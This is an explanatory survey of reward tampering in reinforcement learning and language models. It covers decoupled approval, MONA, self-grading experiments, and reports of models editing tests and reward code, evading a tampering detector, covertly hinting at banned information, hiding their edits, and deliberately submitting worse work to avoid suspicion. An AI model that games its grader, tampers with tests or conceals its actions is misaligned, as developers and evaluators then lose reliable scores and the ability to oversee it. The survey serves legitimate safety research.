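*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* introduced decoupled approval in 2020, a method that protects against tampering with people's feedback. Approval is a person's judgement of an action, including its long-term consequences, so the agent can choose the action with the highest approval at each step. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, takes one, and asks for approval of the other. It learns only from the answer.

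Suppose a person's approval is 1 for work and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to any approval the agent receives on that step. If the agent always asks about the action it takes, it receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

Now suppose the agent chooses the action it takes separately from the action it asks about, and tampers half the time. When it asks about work, it receives a 1 or an 11, which averages 6. When it asks about tampering, it receives a 0 or a 10, which averages 5. Work averages one point more however often the agent tampers and however much tampering adds, so the agent learns to work. Uesato and colleagues prove this for any corruption that adds the same amount to every answer in a given state.

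They concede that this condition is too strong for many real situations. For example, tampering might add 10 only to answers about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, tampering scores 10p on average, while work still averages 1. The agent therefore tampers less and less if p is below 10%, but learns to tamper if p is above 10%. If tampering instead fixed every future answer at 1, the agent would learn nothing more, because all actions would receive the same score.

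Uesato and colleagues tested the method on REALab's apple-collecting task, where the agent can corrupt its feedback by moving blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward maximiser with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
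| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward maximiser with feedback out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The 6% rate matches that of an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so much of the remaining tampering may be accidental. The two approval agents in the table use policy gradients, which directly adjust the probability of each action. In a version based on Q-learning, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

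When Uesato and colleagues tested the tampering detector on an agent that hadn't trained against it, it caught every case. But an agent that trained with the penalty learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval needs no detector, but it does need accurate approval, which came here from a program that had learned from the true rewards. A person giving approval would have to judge actions that the agent might never take, which may be harder.

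Kumar and colleagues point out that REALab can measure how far feedback has changed, but can't distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to keep its feedback intact. Researchers therefore have to compare each design with a baseline, as in the table. This avoids the question of what counts as deliberate, but it means a low rate of tampering in one world is only indirect evidence about an agent's incentives.

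### Approval that doesn't depend on results

Much of the improvement in REALab came from making agents short-sighted, even without decoupling. An agent that sought immediate approval tampered when it came across a block, but didn't seek one out. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a method for preventing reward hacks that take several steps. The agent maximises only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. It gains nothing from an action that only prepares for future tampering, unless the overseer approves of that action.

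One of their tests is a grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can score twice if it first blocks the camera with a box. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using the original team's data, that a neural network with ordinary training did this in 91.5% of cases. With MONA and perfect approval, the network never did this and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

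The overseer has to judge whether a plan seems good without seeing how it turned out. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated why this matters with a language model that summarised loan applications and was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. They replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task. The agent then learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the copy used the hints to make decisions that scored better.

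Without feedback from results, the agent also can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would have difficulty finding something like AlphaGo's move 37, which initially looked like a mistake to top Go players. They didn't recommend the method for the systems of 2025, which they thought developers could monitor in other ways.

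Perfect approval is also unrealistic. Heath replaced it with programs trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to hacking. The best of these runs had no hacking, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. Its agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly failed to complete the task. An agent that has barely learned to push a box is unlikely to have learned to block the camera, so the lack of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

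MONA still depends on sound feedback for the current step. It doesn't prevent tampering that increases reward within a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate its overseer.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses single-step tampering by giving the agent its reward after it selects an action but before it carries the action out. The action then can't affect its own reward, and the paper proves that this removes the agent's incentive to modify its goal or how it is evaluated. An accident or an intruder could still falsify the reward before it arrives. The paper also concludes that, if an agent learns a somewhat different goal from the intended one and has a rich enough choice of actions, only goals that don't depend on an action's consequences can reliably prevent tampering.

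## Do current AI systems break the link?

Language models in training sometimes break the link between the reward given and the reward received. Researchers have seen them rewrite the tests their code had to pass and give their own poor work top marks. But many reports of cheating describe a different problem, in which the grader works as designed and gives bad work a good score.

### Tests, graders and scores

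When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, it writes an answer, a grader scores it, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a set of tests for code, another language model, or a reward model that predicts people's ratings. Designers can't read millions of answers themselves, so they rely on the grader's scores.

The reward given, ř, is then the score that this grader would give the model's actual work if nobody interfered. The reward received, r, is the number that the training algorithm uses to update the model. Tampering with the files that the grader reads, the grader program or the stored score can make r differ from ř. If the model marks its own work, its mark can also make them differ, and ř is the score that an independent grader would have given.

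Suppose a coding task comes with ten tests, and the reward is 1 if the model's program passes all of them and 0 otherwise.

| What the model does | ř | r | Does the link hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a program that works | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Writes a program that works only for the ten tested inputs | 1 | 1 | Yes, but the grader has misjudged the program |
| Writes a program that fails, then changes the tests so that it passes | 0 | 1 | No |
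| Writes a program that fails, then changes the grader or the stored score | 0 | 1 | No |

The program that works only for the tested inputs is a case of reward misspecification, like the boat that circled in the lagoon. More thorough tests would catch it, but they wouldn't stop a model that edits the tests, because a model that can rewrite ten tests can probably rewrite a hundred. To prevent that, the designer has to block the model's access to the test files.

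A model that reads hidden tests or finds a copy of the answers also leaves the link intact, as long as it alters nothing. It has cheated, but the grader gives its program the same score it would give an identical program from anyone else. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists some unintended things that current AIs routinely do to score well, such as writing code that only fits the test cases, training on the test set and downplaying problems. None of these requires altering a grader.

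Whether cheating breaks the link also depends on when it happens. A deployed model usually receives no reward, so there is no r that could differ from ř. If a coding assistant edits a customer's tests to make its program pass, it deceives the customer, and the edit may reveal a habit or an aim that the model acquired in training. But the edit breaks the link only if the developer later trains on that session and counts the false pass as a success. The same is true of cheating in most evaluations.

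### Models that mark their own work

Some training methods use a model's assessment of its own answers. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when that assessment becomes the reward. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, classify film reviews as positive or negative, and summarise news articles in one sentence. They scored every answer from 0 to 1 with an independent measure of accuracy, which for summaries was the overlap in wording with a reference summary.

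Each training run lasted 500 rounds. In one version, the model only answered. In the other two, it also graded its answer from 0 to 1, but only one used that grade as the reward.

| What the model produces | What it receives as reward | Result on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | Independent score | Reward and accuracy both about 0.20 for Llama |
| An answer and a grade | Independent score | Grade about 0.55 above accuracy |
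| An answer and a grade | Its own grade | Grade about 0.92 above accuracy |

When Llama's own grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05.

If ř is the independent score, the model sets its own delusion function each time it writes a grade. The function is the identity if the model grades accurately, and a constant 1 if it always gives full marks. This is very close to Ring and Orseau's delusion box, except that the model operates it by writing a number.

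Africa and Ting also prove that an optimal reward maximiser would always give itself full marks under these conditions. If honest work earns at most w < 1 per round, full marks earn at least 1 − w more. Giving full marks now doesn't prevent the model from doing so again later, so the result holds however much the model values future rewards. For a model whose honest summaries score 0.20, the gain is 0.80 per round.

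The models inflated their grades less on clearer tasks. When the grade controlled the reward, it exceeded accuracy by about 0.20 on film reviews. When the grade did not affect the reward, there was almost no inflation on film reviews or arithmetic, and the models sometimes underrated themselves. Inflation did not always replace real work. Mistral still reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while exaggerating its grades, though Llama mostly abandoned the task.

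Keeping the grade out of the reward removed the incentive to inflate it, but some grades were still false. (Africa and Ting call this decoupling, but it is not the same as decoupled feedback.) On summaries, the models still overrated themselves by 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade counted toward the reward, so the incentive accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92. If a designer used such grades as rewards, the link would be broken from the first round, before the model had learned that high grades increased its reward. Assumption 15 doesn't allow for this, because the error comes from ordinary overconfidence.

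The experiment covers only two small models and a very simple kind of tampering. Africa and Ting caution that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) used a less direct arrangement. Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, rated each of its answers from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria, and the rating became the answer's reward. The rating itself earned a reward only for being a valid number. Training therefore didn't directly teach the model to give higher ratings, but it did favour answers that the model would rate highly.

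Zhong ran this 60 times. Every run started with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. The runs differed only in their random seed and in which of two wordings was used to request the rating, yet the resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed to have feelings, one declared loyalty to a political party, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. One learned to state in its answers that they deserved "a full Band 10/10", which influenced its grader without altering any file or score. The grader received exactly what the model wrote and accepted the claim, so this is a misjudgement and the link held. Zhong describes the work as a toy project and didn't test most of the design choices separately.

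### Models that alter tests and reward code

In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested whether minor cheating could lead to tampering. They trained a language model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes. In an early task, the model could score well by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave the model a task it had never trained on, with access to code that appeared to calculate its reward.

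The model edited that code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of the 45, it also changed tests that might have exposed the edit. A model that hadn't trained on the series never tampered in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model to avoid the early loopholes made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

The trials came after training, so the edited rewards never updated the model and did not break the link. The experiment showed that a model can extend a habit of cheating to editing its reward code without practice at that kind of tampering. The model did this very rarely, and the researchers had built the loopholes on purpose.

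Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has since produced models that broke the link during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them, based on the openly available models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Redwood trained both on coding tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests, without checking how the model had produced it. Both models learned to change the test files. Whenever this made a program pass that would have failed the original tests, ř was 0 and r was 1, and the training algorithm reinforced the tampering.

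Redwood's set-up failed the condition used for simulators that no action may change anything the reward code reads. But Redwood made these models to study reward hacking, so they provide little evidence of how often commercial training produces the same behaviour.

Anthropic's training environments also contained weaknesses that a model could exploit. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) first taught a model ways to cheat, using either synthetic documents or instructions in the prompt. They then trained it on a selection of Anthropic's production coding environments. One of the cheats was to make the test program report a pass whatever the code did, which breaks the link. The model learned to use the cheats, and its behaviour became worse in other ways. It cooperated with malicious people, pretended to share its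 developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code, including the code for this paper.

Because the researchers gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat, this experiment can't show how often a model would discover such methods alone. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) comes closer to answering that question, although in artificial environments. In its four training games, models often learned to exploit loopholes that nobody had told them to exploit. Each game had a different kind of loophole: reward tampering, self-evaluation, misleading performance measures, and rules that applied only in certain contexts.

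Some remedies do more to limit the wider damage than to stop the tampering. When MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their model standard safety training with chat-style prompts, it behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent. In another method, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. Cheating then no longer conflicts with its instructions, so the model is less likely to learn a general disregard for what its developers want. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still have unwanted effects. It also does not repair the link, since the model may keep collecting false rewards throughout training.

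### What evaluators and developers report

In the most prominent recent case of cheating, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the testing software, obtained solutions it wasn't meant to see, and tried to conceal what it had done. Højmark and colleagues add that it used intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

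Extracting a solution or learning about a test does not change the grader, so most of this behaviour resembles a student getting the exam paper in advance. Exploiting a bug might change a score, depending on the bug. In either case, METR was testing a finished model, and no training reward was involved.

The cheating did ruin the measurement. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the attempts to cheat, and METR doesn't consider any of these values reliable. Kumar and colleagues called for a separate measure of performance because of this problem, which here occurred in a model that was no longer in training.

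The detected rate is also a minimum, because it leaves out any cheating that METR missed. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and disclosed the misbehaviour, much of which was fairly open. But Apollo Research, which also tested the model early, found that it mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. The new model may be worse at recognising tests, or it may only write down less of what it recognises. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication.

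Højmark and colleagues summarise related evidence from several of Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a new model's tests and behaviour. In one incident, a version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was clearly thinking about its grader, but it did not alter the answers or the score.

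Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted its answers to match. It could also represent a grader internally without mentioning one. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of this in about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found internal signals that distinguished environments by how easy they were to exploit, and the distinction grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so at least some of that reward depended on the representation.

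OpenAI's o3 behaved similarly partway through training. Højmark and colleagues studied intermediate versions from a run that aimed to increase the model's capabilities and included no safety training. These versions searched for the grader or read it in up to a third of samples on tests designed to detect such behaviour. Reading the grader does not break the link, but a model generally has to find the grader before it can alter it.

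These reports show that current models look for graders, reason about them and exploit their weaknesses. They give no overall rate at which models alter tests, graders or scores during commercial training. The clearest examples of altered rewards in training come from experiments in which researchers left the model able to change its reward.

### Do models aim at the reward?

If a model cares about what its grader rewards, it has a motive to tamper with the grading whenever that is easier than doing the task. Theorists disagree about whether training produces such models. Ordinary behaviour can't settle this, because as long as the grader rewards what the designer wants, a model that tries to please the grader acts just like one that tries to serve the designer.

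Højmark and colleagues distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, about an imaginary world where the grader and another party have opposite preferences. For example, the grader might prefer single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure of reward-seeking is

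gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader prefers single) − (rate of single quotes when the grader prefers double).

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero. One that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, or 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the leadership has a gap of −1. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how an AI responds, so the model can't score highly by copying an example.

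The setup includes an opposing party because a model may infer one party's preferences from another's. In preliminary experiments, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents about a fictional EU law on coding style. The model inferred that the leadership supported the law, and followed it. Similarly, a model that aims to please users might adopt the grader's favourite style by assuming that users like it too. It can't assume this if it has learned that users want the opposite.

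Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but models often treat such a statement as a trick. In one example, a model noticed the supposed preference, decided it was a trap, and sided with OpenAI's leadership.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap identified the right party every time. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points when the grader disagreed with users about one feature of coding style. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader, but it leaves the validation incomplete.

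They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from different stages of the run. For each version, they retrained 36 models, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly than the early one. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed on the other two. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

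Another test looked at honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
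|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times higher when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. For the early version, they were only about twice as high. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it saw any documents. So learning that the grader rewarded finishing barely changed its behaviour, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed it a lot. A natural explanation is that the model already expected graders to reward finished tasks, as they usually do in coding environments.

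None of this breaks the link. A model that lies because its grader rewards lying receives exactly the reward the grader gives. The honesty tests also don't involve Turner's choice between the task and the reward, since finishing was the task. In one transcript that comes closer, a user asked the late version for an odd number, but stray data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. However, the researchers chose that example by hand, and the model didn't try to change the reward signal itself.

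The results for Redwood's two models link the motive to tampering more directly. After gpt-oss-120b learned to alter tests, its average gap in favour of the grader on one feature of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points, while Kimi K2.5's rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so at least in gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded tampering seems to have produced a much broader interest in what graders want. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and more thoroughly than Kimi.

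The evidence of an increase during training comes from only one run, of a model without safety training, on mostly short and simple tasks. Retraining on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. The documents about one party may have been more convincing than those about another, although that wouldn't explain why the gap grew between stages. Models don't always recall the implanted beliefs while working, so a failure to find reward-seeking could mean either that it is absent or that the method didn't work.

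That ambiguity affects the one attempt to repeat the study on an open model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training may not have encouraged reward-seeking, or its beliefs about the grader may not have changed enough to affect its behaviour. In either case, the o3 result hasn't yet been shown to hold for reinforcement learning in general.

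Differences in training might explain why reward-seeking emerges in one model and not another. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026) developed a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tested it on several training pipelines and models. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours reasoning about reward. It proposes more varied training as one pressure that makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

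A simplified calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 tasks. If they are all of one kind, training can reward 10,000 times a trick that suits only that kind. If the tasks are spread evenly over 100 kinds, training can reward each such trick only 100 times, but it can still reward reasoning about the grader 10,000 times. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. The required variety grows roughly as a power of that initial rarity.

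The toy model predicts only a direction, not how common reward-seeking will be in any particular system. The o3 study can't test the prediction about variety because it compares stages of one run, which doesn't separate the effect of varied tasks from the effect of more training. A direct test would train copies of the same model on more and less varied tasks, with equal computation, and compare the gaps.

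### How deliberate is the tampering?

If "deliberately" means that an agent takes an action because it produces a false reward, then Llama's inflated grades were deliberate once training began to reward them, and so were the test edits made by Redwood's models. Neither case requires the model to plan. Højmark and colleagues point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their study, that a model can learn a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about its reward.

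A model can act on a habit like this even when it has no incentive to. Suppose it has learned to edit the tests whenever a task looks hard, and it then writes a program that would have passed the original tests. It gains nothing from the edit, and r happens to equal ř, but the edited tests would also have accepted a program that failed the original ones. This is a counterexample to Assumption 15, because the model tampered without an incentive.

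The evidence of planning is stronger in the seven trials where Anthropic's experimental model also altered the tests that might have exposed it, and in the case where Claude Mythos made its solution worse to avoid suspicion. Both models seem to have anticipated how someone might check their work, but neither changed a reward that was used to train it. The cases where the link did break during training can be explained without assuming as much foresight, because the training algorithm could strengthen any tampering that happened to score well.

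When the reward was easy to reach, current models did not need anything close to the high intelligence that Everitt and Hutter associated with wireheading. An 8-billion-parameter model that struggled to summarise a news article could still write itself a high grade, and changing a test file takes little skill for a model that already writes code. Capability matters more when designers have made some effort to protect the grader. GPT-5.6 Sol's testers had hidden their tests, so the model had to find a weakness in the environment before it could learn what the tests contained.
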